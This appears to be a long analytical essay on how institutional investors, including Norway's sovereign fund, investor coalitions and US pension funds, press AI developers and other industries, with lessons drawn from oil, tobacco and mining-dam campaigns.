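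The fund has acted more forcefully on other subjects than on AI. In 2024 it filed its own climate proposals at three American energy companies, and the one that went to a vote, at Kinder Morgan, got about 31%. It also voted against ExxonMobil's lead independent director after the company sued Arjuna Capital and Follow This. In 2026 it supported every director at Alphabet and all but John Elkann at Meta. The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann’s reappointment* reports that the fund thought he had too little time for the job. At Palantir it backed the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace's request for a human rights assessment, according to The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3tn fund backs a human-rights review at Palantir*.

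The fund would almost certainly oppose a proposal to halt or delay a model, because it rejects requests that appear to "impose a strategy" or prescribe detailed methods. It would be much more likely to support a request that a developer publish which test results would lead it to withhold a model, and the filers could quote the fund's words about additional controls for severe risks.

The fund's policy on executive pay could do more to encourage caution than its view on AI. It wants chief executives to receive much of their pay in shares that they can't sell for five to ten years, and it voted against Microsoft's pay plan in 2024 and Alphabet's in 2026 for this reason. Microsoft's performance awards cover three years. An executive who must hold shares for ten years has more to lose if a hasty release causes a disaster in year six, though also more to gain if the company beats its competitors.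 The fund and other managers argued for longer holding periods for three years, and in 2025 ISS changed its American policy to look favourably on such awards. The fund's reports describe no similar campaign on AI.

### An enthusiastic customer

In its strategy for 2026 to 2028, the fund declares itself "all-in" on using AI and aims to halve manual processes, according to European Pensions' *NBIM ‘all-in on AI’ as it publishes updated strategy*.

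A spokesperson told TradeArabia that the fund's staff who monitor environmental and social risk have used Anthropic's Claude since November 2024. Since 2025 the fund has used language models to screen every company on the day it enters the equity portfolio. The models search public information, including small local-language news outlets, for signs of problems such as forced labour, corruption or fraud, and staff review the results before deciding anything. The fund says it has sold shares several times before other investors noticed the problem.

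The fund's dependence on AI companies' profits is a bigger obstacle to restraint than its own use of AI, which is consistent with wanting AI's makers to be careful. At the end of 2025, 52.95% of its money was invested in the United States, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Long-term value*. In mid-2024, technology companies made up about 26% of its shares and nine of its ten largest holdings, and Cyprus Mail credited them with driving a 12.5% return on its shares in six months. Smith Ihenacho said at the time that the fund didn't "want to discourage the use of AI". A pause by the largest developers could cost the fund a great deal in the short run, and its mandate is to seek the highest return at an acceptable risk.

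### Exclusion, and why the fund can't use it now

Exclusion is the fund's strongest tool. Until November 2025, an independent Council on Ethics appointed by the finance ministry could recommend that the fund stop investing in a company over its products or conduct. The central bank's board then decided whether to exclude the company, put it under observation or try to get it to change first. For example, the council recommended excluding the French company Bolloré in 2024 over abuses at palm oil plantations in Cameroon. The bank tried talks with the company, then excluded it the next year.

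The bank announced ten exclusions in 2025, including that of the American machinery maker Caterpillar over its role in Israel's warfare. Dingsøyr (2026), in *Johansen har klare krav til nye regler for oljefondet*, writes that the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, paused the council's work after that decision. In November the government appointed a committee to review the ethical rules and introduced temporary ones, under which the bank can't exclude companies or put them under observation but can reverse earlier decisions. The council still monitors companies and can tell the bank where talks or votes might help. The campaign group ICAN Norway, in *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, complains that parliament skipped its usual committee procedure.

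According to some accounts of the suspension, the government also feared that the fund would have to sell its shares in large technology companies. This is plausible, because if the council could object to how the Israeli military used Caterpillar's machines, it could have objected to cloud services on the same grounds, and Microsoft had just confirmed parts of the Guardian's story about its own. But the fund's 2025 report doesn't give this reason, and Dingsøyr links the suspension to Caterpillar, so the motive is unconfirmed.

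In its October 15, 2026 report, the committee recommended giving the central bank more responsibility for following up on companies, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The committee also recommended letting the fund invest in some companies tied to nuclear weapons, which drew furious criticism, according to News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). Amnesty International France's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* warns that the changes could weaken independent checks on human rights. These are proposals, and the temporary rules are meant to last until a new framework replaces them.

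The fund can still sell a company's shares if it thinks a social or environmental problem will hurt their value. In 2025 it sold or declined to buy shares in 58 companies for this reason. The company stays in the ministry's index after such a sale, so the managers fall behind the index if its shares do well. This risk, which matters for large companies, doesn't arise when the bank excludes a company, because the company then leaves the index too.

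Given the sums involved, the fund is unlikely to sell a big AI developer this way. The 575 companies it had sold for such reasons by the end of 2024 would together have been worth about 60 billion kroner, or roughly $6 billion. Its Microsoft stake is worth about $50 billion, or 3% of its equity portfolio. If the fund sold Microsoft and the company then beat the rest of the market by 20 percentage points in a year, the portfolio would trail its index by about 0.6 points. By comparison, all the fund's sales of this kind cost it 0.04 points in 2025.

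If the fund sold its Microsoft shares, it would also lose its vote. The sale might embarrass Microsoft, but the shares would go to other investors, many of whom vote for fewer AI proposals than the fund does. The threat of a sale could still be useful if a board believed it. But Norway has suspended exclusions, so for now no AI developer faces the threat of the fund selling its shares on ethical grounds.

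## Investor coalitions and votes against directors

Norway's $2.3 trillion fund talks to companies and votes on its own. Smaller investors often approach a company together, and an investor of any size can vote against the directors it blames for a problem. Neither method depends on Rule 14a-8, so investors could still use both if the SEC rescinded the rule.

### How a coalition presses companies

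Coalition members agree on a list of requests and divide up the target companies, so that one investor or a small group leads the talks with each. Members use a scorecard to see which companies have met the requests and to compare a company with its competitors. If a company won't talk or change, members can escalate by naming it publicly, filing a shareholder proposal or voting against its directors.

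The World Benchmarking Alliance, an Amsterdam organisation that scores companies on their contribution to the UN's development goals, has convened the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI since September 2022. According to the alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), the coalition grew from 32 investors with $6.9 trillion to 64 with $11.3 trillion by November 2025. The asset managers Amundi, Boston Common, Candriam and Fidelity International lead it, and 14 civil society groups contribute research. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are not members. The $11.3 trillion covers everything the members manage, including assets that carry no votes, so it is a poor guide to their voting power at any AI company.

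At first the coalition asked 44 companies only to publish principles for ethical AI. Since February 2024 it has made four requests of a longer list of companies:

1. Publish ethical principles for developing, using or buying AI.
2. Put strong governance and oversight in place wherever the company develops or uses AI.
3. Show how the company applies its principles in particular products and services.
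4. Assess the effects of its AI, especially on human rights and in high-risk uses.

The coalition asks for oversight in its governance request and mostly for disclosure in the others. It also gives members optional criteria to use in their meetings. One of these goes further than the requests, saying that a company's AI governance body should have a mandate to veto new and existing products. A body with that power could stop a dangerous release, but the coalition doesn't specify when it should.

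Alliance members write to a company to ask for a meeting. The investor relations department usually replies, and it can either bring in the company's own experts or keep investors away from them. Members then report to the Alliance, which tracks progress at each company and holds a call every quarter. According to the coalition's award entry, published by PRI, each investor still makes its own voting decisions. This independence should reduce the antitrust risk.

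By November 2025, investors had approached 76 companies, of which 52 had replied and 31 had agreed to a meeting. Some of the replies were only acknowledgments. Telecom companies were among the most willing to talk, with 15 of 20 agreeing to discuss AI, compared with 10 of 17 software companies.

Among the big American developers, only Microsoft had substantive discussions with the coalition, and it gave investors access to its Chief Responsible AI Officer. Alphabet and Amazon did little more than acknowledge the letters, and the Alliance lists Meta as unresponsive. The coalition didn't target OpenAI or Anthropic, neither of which was publicly traded at the time. Most of its meetings were therefore with companies that don't build the most capable models.

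The Alliance has now escalated by publishing a table of which companies replied. It recommends that investors also approach boards directly and file shareholder proposals. Such proposals would draw support in Europe. *NY Common joins allocator push on company AI transparency* (2026) reports that European asset managers backed 84% of the better-supported AI proposals in a 2025 Morningstar study, compared with 41% for American managers.

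### Would the companies have acted anyway?

In the coalition's first phase, 19 of its 44 targets published AI principles for the first time. The World Benchmarking Alliance says some companies privately credited the coalition with prompting or speeding up their decision to publish, but it doesn't name them.

The timing gives some reason to doubt the coalition's influence. Of 100 companies that the Alliance has followed since 2020, only one published AI principles for the first time between the 2020 and 2021 assessments, and another 15 did so by early 2023. The coalition launched well into that second period, so some of the 15 had probably published before any letter arrived. Technology companies also had other new reasons to state a policy on AI, since ChatGPT came out two months after the launch and the EU was already writing its AI Act.

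Comparing the coalition's targets with other companies would provide better evidence, and the figures for 2025 allow a rough comparison. Nine of the 200 companies on the Alliance's scorecard published principles for the first time that year, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*. Six were among the coalition's 76 targets (about 8%), and three were among the other 124 companies (about 2%). However, the coalition picks prominent companies, which may be more likely to publish anyway, and some companies in both groups already had principles. Two of the six targets that published, Analog Devices and MTN, had never replied to the investors.

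I think the coalition probably led some companies to publish AI principles sooner, which is easy for a company to do, but it has seen much less progress on its harder requests. In the Alliance's latest results, 77 of the 200 companies had AI principles, but only 24 explained how they governed AI internally, and none could show that it had carried out comprehensive human rights impact assessments of its AI systems. Microsoft came closest. After shareholders complained about its government customers, it commissioned a study of technology it licenses to law enforcement. The number of companies publishing their first principles fell from 19 in 2024 to 9 in 2025, although the coalition was by then pressing nearly twice as many companies as at the start.

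Scoring companies on their published documents can also overlook restraint in how they use AI. Nintendo avoids using generative AI tools to design its games, partly because of legal risks, but it has no separate AI policy, so it doesn't meet the coalition's most basic request. A developer with well-written principles would meet that request even if it released products faster than anyone else in the industry.

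### The Principles for Responsible Investment

The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) is a UN-supported network that launched in 2006. Investors who join it promise, among other things, to consider ESG matters when they invest and to raise them with companies.

PRI's work on AI consists mainly of helping its members learn. Abrams, who leads its work on governance and social issues, describes efforts to connect AI to members' existing work, point members to guidance, bring in technical experts, support private equity investors and let members compare their methods. Abrams suggests asking companies which AI systems they use, how the board oversees them and how staff report problems to senior management. These are sensible questions for a bank or a retailer, but a frontier developer could answer them all without revealing what would make it withhold a model.

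PRI's members are more worried about AI than this modest programme might suggest. At its 20th anniversary event in London, 66% of poll respondents thought AI's downside risk over the next five years was at least as great as that of climate change. The poll is weak evidence about investors in general, because attendees are unusually interested in these risks. The five-year horizon also makes AI's risk look larger by comparison, since much of the damage from climate change will come later. Still, the audience had spent years working on climate change, and investors have no AI campaign as large as their climate campaigns.

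Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams report the poll in an account of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in 2026. They found investors "largely absent from the stage" over its two days. They think investors could give governments evidence of AI's financial risks and help shape regulation. Shaping regulation may do more for restraint than anything a coalition asks of one company, because regulation can bind every developer at once. But investors could also use such meetings to argue for lighter rules.

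### What three investors expect

Legal & General, Railpen and Federated Hermes have each gone further than PRI by publishing their expectations of companies, which Majority Action reprints or summarises.

Legal & General's list is the most practical. The firm asks companies to name a director or committee responsible for AI risk and to train the board at least once a year. It also asks them to assess product safety throughout a product's life, identify high-risk systems and describe how they reduce the danger. It says companies exposed to high-risk systems should consider an outside assessment. An investor can check most of these items, but a company could complete them all and still release a product regardless of what the assessment found.

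Railpen, which manages pensions for British railway workers, takes the wider view of harm that a universal owner would. It wants companies to be accountable for AI's effects on society, including discrimination, misinformation, emissions and lost jobs, and to match their precautions to the potential impact. Railpen has made responsible AI a priority until 2030 and is concentrating on technology, finance and health care.

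Federated Hermes scores companies on "Responsible AI Maturity", then talks to them about energy use, governance, safety in high-risk settings, transparency and the treatment of workers. It concentrates on firms that build applications with AI rather than the developers of the most capable models. It reasons that these firms' product design, safeguards and data handling determine how most people encounter AI. Smaller companies also give investors better access to management.

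The coalition's experience supports the point about access, since the largest companies were the hardest to reach. Federated Hermes gave the same reasoning in a report on its investments in small and mid-sized companies, a group that excludes Microsoft and Alphabet. Focusing on smaller companies makes sense for harms that depend on how a business uses AI, such as a biased hiring tool, but it does little about dangers that arise in building the model. A company that uses a model can add a filter or change supplier, but it can't make the developer delay training, and people who would misuse a dangerous model will still get access to it through other products.

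American public pension funds have mostly raised different subjects. CalSTRS, which serves California's teachers, spoke to executives at 18 companies in 2025 about AI's effect on their workforces. New York State's fund is pressing Amazon, Meta and others to disclose more about job cuts they attribute to AI.

### Voting against a director

Directors stand for election whether or not anyone files a proposal, so an investor unhappy with a company's handling of AI can vote against the director responsible. San Francisco's and California's largest public funds have also made votes against directors a penalty for excluding shareholder proposals. The San Francisco fund's *Proxy Voting Guidelines* (SFERS, 2026) allow it to oppose the whole board if a company omits a proposal without the SEC's explicit agreement. SEC staff no longer give that agreement, so any new exclusion could trigger such a vote.

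Voting out a director is very hard. If BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast 27% of the votes at Microsoft and supported the director, opponents would need more than two thirds of the remaining votes. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders can elect every director themselves.

A much smaller protest vote can still have an effect. SFERS expects a board to talk to its shareholders once 20% oppose a director. Florida SBA's *Corporate Governance Principles and Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2026), which governs voting by Florida's state pension fund, cites research by Del Guercio, Seery and Woidtke, who found that a quarter of companies targeted by campaigns to vote against directors forced out their chief executive. But these campaigns often target companies that are performing badly, and some of those executives would have lost their jobs anyway.

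In 2025 three American funds had policies on opposing directors over AI, according to Responsible Investor's *US pension funds to target directors over AI oversight failings*. San Francisco's fund was the first to adopt one, followed by Vermont's, whose board approved the Vermont Pension Investment Commission's *Global Proxy Voting Policy* (2025) on March 25. The third was Florida's, with $257 billion. CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, added a one-sentence policy in April 2026, quoted in full in Ervine's *Voting Guidelines* (2026). Majority Action had found that none of the 25 largest public funds mentioned AI in their voting policies. The CalPERS policy makes that finding out of date, and the finding is also hard to reconcile with Responsible Investor's report about Florida.

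The conditions differ a good deal:

| Fund | When it may oppose a director over AI | Must harm come first? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | Poor oversight has caused material harm to shareholders | Yes, to shareholders |
| Vermont | Poor oversight has materially affected shareholders | Yes, to shareholders |
| Railpen | There is evidence of "egregious social impact" and of inadequate governance | Yes, to society |
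| Florida (2025) | The board has failed to set risk guidelines, review management's proposals and establish expertise | No |
| CalPERS | There is evidence of failed or insufficient oversight of AI risks | No |

All five funds keep their discretion, and none is known to have used its AI policy against a director of a large AI developer. The closest thing to a test was a 2026 vote at American Electric Power, a utility. Majority Action urged shareholders to oppose directors of energy companies that were expanding fossil fuel infrastructure to supply AI data centers. Ben Fowke, who chairs American Electric Power's finance committee, still won 97.48% of the vote, according to PRI's *Vote on Ben Fowke (Chair of the Finance Committee)*.

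Pension funds do vote against directors over other issues. CalPERS voted against 412 directors over climate oversight in the 2025 season, according to Morrison (2026), in *CalPERS*. It could also vote against directors under its AI policy, though Lindsey Stewart of Morningstar told Responsible Investor that such policies were unlikely to become widespread. Many institutions are removing detail from their voting policies to give themselves more freedom.

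### Waiting for shareholders to lose money

Under San Francisco's policy, the fund generally ignores AI oversight when it votes unless there has been a material incident. After such an incident, it looks for evidence that poor oversight materially harmed shareholders, identifies the directors responsible, and decides whether the board's oversight, response or disclosure fell short. It may vote against those directors only after taking these steps.

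If a developer released a model that helped someone plan an attack, and the police stopped the attack at the last moment, investors would learn something important about the company's oversight without losing any money. The San Francisco and Vermont policies would give them no grounds to act. If the attack succeeded and the share price fell, the funds would have grounds, but the next election of directors could be nearly a year away. The share price may even rise while a company takes more risk, because investors see faster growth before they see the damage.

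Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams use the term "evidence dilemma" for a similar problem in regulation, where the harm has usually happened by the time a risk is proven.

These policies could plausibly help prevent data leaks and product recalls, because directors who expect to lose their seats over a harm will try to avoid it. They are probably less effective against a catastrophe, because losing a board seat is a tiny penalty compared with the damage, and a director may reasonably expect the disaster not to happen during their term.

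The better defence is that outsiders can't easily judge a board's oversight before something goes wrong. Abrams cites an ISS analysis of more than 3,000 American companies, which found that only about 8% disclosed any board oversight of AI. A fund that opposed directors wherever that disclosure was missing would vote against boards at more than nine in ten of those companies, most of which pose no serious danger.

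A fund could avoid this by applying a stricter rule only to companies that build the most capable models. San Francisco's fund already acts on other subjects before harm occurs. It says in the same guidelines that it will oppose the chair of the governance committee at a large American company that doesn't clearly disclose how its board oversees environmental or social issues. It could do the same at a developer that hasn't published which test results would lead the developer to withhold a model. CalPERS's wording is broad enough to allow such a vote today.

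Investors also vote against directors for poor returns, which could threaten a board that chose restraint. Florida SBA will generally oppose outside directors who have served at least four years if the company has lost money for its shareholders over both three and five years and ranks in the bottom quarter of its peers. A developer that paused for a year after a long boom would almost certainly not meet these conditions, but the rule still gives a cautious board only limited time. Florida's commitment to enforce it is firmer than any of the five funds' commitments on AI.

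### Frontier safety and pauses

None of the requests, expectations or voting policies in this section mentions superintelligence, a pause in development or frontier safety frameworks. In these frameworks, developers set out the dangerous abilities they test for in their most capable models and what they will do if they find them. The items closest to these topics are the coalition's interest in a veto over products, its request for evidence that companies test their systems by attacking them, Legal & General's attention to high-risk systems, and Norway's call for additional controls on severe risks.

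The coalition's requests are mild, probably because 64 investors have to agree on them, most of its targets don't build frontier models, and its founders were concerned with human rights rather than with losing control of AI. Legal caution may also discourage a coalition from asking several competitors to slow down at once. The rules for shareholder proposals can't explain why the requests are mild, because an investor can ask about anything in a private meeting.

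The coalition already asks companies for evidence of adversarial testing. Its members could also ask Microsoft, the one large American developer that met with them, which test result would lead it to stop a release.

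## What shareholder pressure changed in oil, tobacco and other industries

Investors have been filing AI proposals for only about three years, too short a time to know what the proposals will achieve. Investors have pressed oil, tobacco and mining companies for much longer. The closest comparison to restraint on AI is a campaign asking a company to do less of something profitable, such as pumping oil or selling cigarettes. Few campaigns have asked for that much, so most of the research concerns milder requests.

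### How often companies agree

*Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, is one of the largest studies of private engagement. It covers a big asset manager's talks with 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009, which the researchers divided into 2,152 sequences. They counted a sequence as successful if the company made the change the manager wanted. The success rate was 18%, and the median time from first contact to success was one year.

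Governance requests succeeded 24% of the time, but environmental and social requests succeeded only 13% of the time, even though the manager made more contacts for each one (3.7, against 2.2 for governance). Companies agreed more often when they had a reputation to protect and the means to change, and when the manager worked with other investors.

Shares of companies that agreed beat those of similar-sized companies by 7.1% over the following year, while the market didn't react to refusals. Either the changes were good for business, or companies agreed more readily when business was already improving. Either way, 13% is probably too optimistic for a request that would cost the company a lot of money.

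The 18% also isn't a measure of the manager's influence. Some of those companies would have made the change without any meeting.

### Choosing companies that will say yes

Selection bias affects any study that compares the companies investors approached with the ones they left alone. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies already plan to set a climate target next year. Investors study the companies and write to 25 of them, including 15 of those 20. Even if the letters change nothing, 60% of the companies that received one will have a target a year later, compared with 7% of the others.

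*Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2026) examines how Climate Action 100+ chose the companies it targeted. When the coalition launched in December 2017, it took its first hundred targets mechanically from a ranking of the largest corporate emitters. Six months later it added 61 more without publishing a criterion. Investors told Hastreiter that they had chosen these for their importance to the energy transition and for regional balance, so the investors' own knowledge of the companies could have influenced the choice.

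Hastreiter then compared changes in both groups with changes at other big emitters in the same industries. The coalition had no detectable effect on climate disclosure or on emissions per unit of output, such as a tonne of steel. The companies' targets did become more ambitious for 2035 and 2050, but not for 2025. Most of that effect came from the 61 hand-picked companies. Their 2050 targets improved by 1.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 for the first hundred, where the evidence for any effect was weak.

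The members' average stake in the target companies rose from 4% in 2017 to 19.5% in 2023, but Hastreiter found little sign that a larger combined stake produced better results. The trillions of dollars that coalitions advertise may therefore be a poor guide to what they can achieve.

In the coalition's defense, it didn't explicitly ask for lower emissions until 2023, and Hastreiter's emissions data end in 2022. Picking receptive companies is also a sensible use of a small staff. But we can't infer from results at receptive companies what would happen at the others, and the AI coalition described earlier had substantive talks with only one of the big American developers.

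A researcher can avoid selection bias by choosing at random which companies to contact. For *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, Heeb and Kölbel (2024) worked with a firm that compiles stock indexes, including climate indexes that were due to exclude any company without a science-based climate target. The firm wrote to 300 companies drawn at random from 1,227 and encouraged them to set a target. After a year, 21.0% of the companies it contacted had committed to a target, compared with 15.7% of the rest.

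In an updated account, *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action*, Kölbel and Heeb (2024) put the difference at 6.4 percentage points after two years. They also found that the letter reduced companies' reported emissions by about 18% after four years. That reduction is surprisingly large, because if the extra 6.4% of companies had cut their emissions to zero and no others had changed, the average reduction would have been only about 6%. Either the letter also affected companies that would have set a target anyway or that never did, or the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

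This is the best evidence that a polite request can change a company, but the request was easy to agree to and was backed by a credible penalty for refusing.

BlackRock held nearly 7,000 climate engagements between 2020 and 2024. *Climate Risk Engagements* (Derrien, Garel and colleagues, 2026) compared companies that BlackRock approached in 2020 and 2021 with other companies, before and after the engagements. The approached companies became 20 percentage points more likely to answer a standard climate questionnaire and 4.4 points more likely to commit to a science-based target. Their emissions per dollar of sales fell modestly, but their total emissions didn't fall, and neither did their production or sales.

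At the companies it talked to, BlackRock voted for directors more often and for climate proposals less often. If a company then did nothing, BlackRock later gave its directors less support. Talks between an asset manager and a company may therefore reduce votes for a proposal at first and add pressure on the board later.

*Divestment and Engagement* (2023) is more encouraging about emissions. It reports that companies cut emissions when green investors bought their shares, but not when those investors sold. According to Altiorem's summary of the research, *Divestment and engagement*, emissions fell by 3.08% over four years when green funds' ownership rose by 1%. Selection could explain this result too, because green funds have reason to buy companies that they expect to cut emissions.

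### Selling shares and voting them

Selling shares on the stock market takes no money from the company, since another investor buys them. A sale can still hurt the company if it lowers the share price. The company must then offer investors a higher return when it raises money, and some projects will no longer be worth the cost.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how much a company's share price falls when some investors refuse to hold its shares. The effect depends on how much of the market's money those investors have, how many companies they target, and how closely the targeted shares move with the rest of the market. Socially conscious investors have less than 2% of American stock market wealth and target about a quarter of companies. The targeted shares behave much like the others, so other investors will buy them at a tiny discount.

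The resulting rise in the cost of capital is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. On $80 billion, roughly what Anthropic raised in its IPO, that would be about $3.5 million a year. Investors who refuse to hold the shares would have to make up more than 80% of the market to make a real difference. Berk and van Binsbergen checked this against companies entering and leaving the index tracked by the largest social index fund, and found little effect on their share prices.

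The figure might be higher for AI because a few AI developers make up a large part of the market, and investors can't easily replace their shares with similar ones. But more investors want to buy these shares than sell them.

Berk and van Binsbergen recommend keeping the shares and voting them. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) gives a theoretical reason. In its model, a company can stay dirty and cause harm *h*, or pay a cost *d* to become clean. Cleaning up is good for society if *h* is greater than *d*. Each shareholder gives the welfare of other people a weight *λ* between 0 and 1.

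Suppose a factory does $100 million of harm and would cost $60 million to clean up. The net benefit to society of the clean-up is $40 million, and a shareholder who owns one millionth of the company would lose $60. If the shareholder cares about others only one hundredth as much as about their own wealth (*λ* = 0.01), the net benefit counts for $400,000 in their decision. That outweighs the $60 loss, so they vote for the clean-up. If most shareholders care even slightly about others, the company becomes clean.

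Selling shares requires far more goodwill than voting. Selfish investors buy the cheap shares and undo part of the effect, so only people who care a great deal will sell. If most investors care only about money, voting does nothing and selling works better, though neither generally gives the best result.

The argument for voting assumes that the vote is binding, that shareholders vote their own preferences and that everyone knows how large the harm is. These assumptions fit AI badly. Votes on AI proposals are advisory, asset managers cast most of them on financial grounds, and people disagree enormously about how dangerous AI is. An expected harm of uncertain size is easy to dismiss, especially when avoiding it would mean losing a year of revenue. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders would also have to care about the harm, because they control most of the votes.

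### Three new directors at ExxonMobil

In late 2020, Engine No. 1, a tiny new hedge fund, began a campaign to replace four of ExxonMobil's directors. It had spent $35 million on about 0.02% of the company. Engine No. 1 called ExxonMobil's focus on fossil fuels an "existential business risk". Argus Media's *Exxon dealt major blow in climate revolt* lists ISS and big pension funds in California and New York among the campaign's supporters.

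Three of the four candidates won seats on ExxonMobil's board in the May 2021 vote. Axios' *Climate activists score a third ExxonMobil board seat* (2021) attributes the result to the backing of large shareholders such as BlackRock and State Street and to several years of uneven financial results. Exxon had lost $22.4 billion in 2020, when the pandemic cut demand for oil, so even investors who didn't care about the climate could have wanted new directors.

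Exxon changed some of its climate policies. In January 2022 it announced an ambition to reach net zero emissions from the operations it controls by 2050. The new directors were probably not the only cause, since Morningstar pointed out at the time of the vote that Exxon was already moving toward several of the campaign's demands, including emissions targets and tighter control of spending.

Exxon's production still rose 27%, from the equivalent of 3.7 million barrels of oil a day in 2021 (ExxonMobil, 2022) to 4.7 million in 2025, which ExxonMobil (2026) called its highest output in more than 40 years. The company's 2021 results also included a plan to raise capital spending from $16.6 billion to at least $21 billion. The company had cut its greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output by more than 20%, but that measure leaves out the much larger emissions from customers burning the fuel.

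Much of the growth came from Exxon's $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources in 2024, which more than doubled its production in the Permian Basin, an oilfield in Texas and New Mexico. *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the three directors went along with the deal. A spokesman for the fund explained, "We need oil and gas in the short-term." The purchase added at least 650,000 barrels a day to Exxon's total, though those wells would have kept producing under their old owner.

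Shareholders earned 29% a year over the five years to the end of 2025, so they had little financial reason to complain. By October 2026, with oil above $100 a barrel because of the war with Iran, *ExxonMobil and Chevron top Q3 estimates on higher prices and strong output* (Chapman, 2026) reported record production again. Exxon had meanwhile sued Arjuna Capital and Follow This over a request for faster emissions cuts.

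### A majority vote at Chevron, and promises at BP and Shell

On the same day as Exxon's election, 61% of the votes at Chevron supported a proposal from Follow This asking the company to substantially reduce the emissions from the fuel it sells. An oil company can't cut those emissions much without selling less oil or capturing the carbon. This is about as close as a majority of shareholders at a large company has come to voting for restraint.

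Chevron responded to the vote a few months later with a modest target for emissions per unit of energy, which it could meet while producing more. It then bought a competitor, Hess, and contributed to the record output of 2026. The vote was advisory, and shareholders did not go on to remove the board.

In 2019, members of Climate Action 100+ filed a proposal asking BP to explain how its strategy fitted the goals of the Paris climate agreement. The board supported it, and it won 99% of the vote. In August 2020, BP went further and promised to cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. No vote required the cut, and it was not among the coalition's three standard requests, which cover board oversight, targets and disclosure. But the pressure for a credible climate plan surely contributed to the decision, as did the collapse in oil prices that spring, which made growth look like a poor investment.

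Shareholders had helped push BP to promise a cut in oil and gas production, but BP did not keep the promise. Oil and gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and BP's shares trailed those of competitors that had stayed with oil. BP reduced the planned cut to 25% in February 2023 and abandoned it two years later, when it announced that production would grow. Pressure from other shareholders contributed to the reversal. By the time BP abandoned the cut, Elliott, an activist hedge fund, had built a large stake and was pressing the company to spend less on renewable energy.

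Shell announced in 2021 that its oil production had peaked and would fall by 1 to 2% a year. In June 2023 it said it had already made the reduction and would keep output steady until 2030. It had done so largely by selling its Permian fields to ConocoPhillips, which kept pumping, so the sale didn't necessarily reduce the amount of oil those fields produced.

Later that month the Church of England, a founding member of Climate Action 100+, announced it would sell its oil and gas shares. Hastreiter describes the decision as a reaction to the weakened targets at BP and Shell. The sale did not lead either company to restore its targets. S&P Global put the combined output of three large European oil companies at 6 million barrels a day by the end of 2025, up from 5.74 million a year earlier.

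High prices can't explain all of this. Fortune (2025) reported that Exxon, Chevron and Shell were raising production even though the market was heading for a glut and American oil had fallen to about $60 a barrel, near the point where companies struggle to make money. The largest producers could still profit at that price and expected smaller ones to suffer first. An AI developer with more money than its rivals might reason the same way about a downturn.

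### Tobacco

Investors have tried harder to cut off tobacco than any other industry. CalPERS decided to sell its tobacco shares in 2000, and Norway's sovereign fund excluded tobacco producers in 2010. Many universities, insurers and health funds did the same. Church investors instead stayed on as shareholders. They had been filing proposals at the companies since the 1980s, including some that asked the companies to leave the tobacco business.

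Tobacco companies went on selling cigarettes, and their shares did very well. In 2016 a consultant estimated that CalPERS's ban on tobacco investments had cost the fund about $3 billion. CalPERS kept the ban and extended it to money run by outside managers. Philip Morris International still sells around 600 billion cigarettes a year, though it earns a growing part of its revenue from smokeless products.

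Smoking has become much less common in rich countries. In the United States, about 42% of adults smoked in 1965, and about one in ten do now. Taxes, bans on advertising and indoor smoking, lawsuits and medical evidence account for most of the decline. Divestment may have helped by making the industry less respectable and its lobbyists less welcome, but nobody has measured that effect, and it would be hard to separate from the others.

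Tobacco companies were an especially poor target for a campaign to raise the cost of capital, because they hardly need to raise any. They pay for their factories out of sales and return billions to shareholders. AI developers, by contrast, are raising huge sums to pay for computing power, so refusing to buy their newly issued shares would directly withhold money from them. Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that even this would stop a profitable project, because other investors would step in, and the record IPOs of 2026 support their view.

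### Mine-waste dams after Brumadinho

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding back waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. No public list of such dams existed at the time, so investors could not find out how many their companies owned.

The Church of England Pensions Board and the ethics council of Sweden's national pension funds organised a group of investors with more than $10 trillion. In spring 2019 they wrote to about 700 mining companies and asked each to publish the location, height, construction method and safety history of every waste dam it had. They wanted a reply within 45 days, signed by the chief executive or chair. Most of the largest companies answered, though many small ones never did, and in January 2020 a public database opened with details of more than 1,700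 dams.

The investors also wanted a common safety standard. PRI, the UN's environment programme and the association of large mining companies (ICMM) convened an expert panel to write one, and published it in August 2020. ICMM's members promised to meet the standard at their most dangerous dams by August 2023 and at the rest by August 2025. A new institute is setting up independent audits.

Investors can claim credit for the database, because no government had asked for one and the companies had not volunteered it. They were only partly responsible for the standard, since the industry also feared further disasters and stricter laws, and Brazil had already banned the type of dam that failed. But investors were among the three bodies that convened the work on the standard, and they kept the issue on the agenda of companies outside Brazil.

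The disaster, public anger and Brazilian regulators led Vale to cut production. Four days after the collapse, the company said it would close its remaining dams of that type, which meant temporarily giving up about a tenth of its iron ore output. The investors' letter came more than two months later.

Even a disaster doesn't always prompt investors to campaign for disclosure. In 2015 another Brazilian dam, at a mine that Vale owned jointly with BHP, had collapsed and killed 19 people, but no worldwide campaign followed.

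### What companies conceded, and how AI compares

Companies gave way most easily when investors asked for information or a distant target, and least when they asked for lower sales:

| Request | What happened | What else was pushing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | More companies answered climate questionnaires; large miners listed their dams | Other investors and campaigners; the Brumadinho disaster |
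| Governance | Three new directors at Exxon | A $22.4 billion loss |
| Distant climate targets | More ambitious, mainly at hand-picked companies | Some companies may have planned them already |
| Safety practice | A common standard for mine-waste dams | Deaths, new laws and fear of more |
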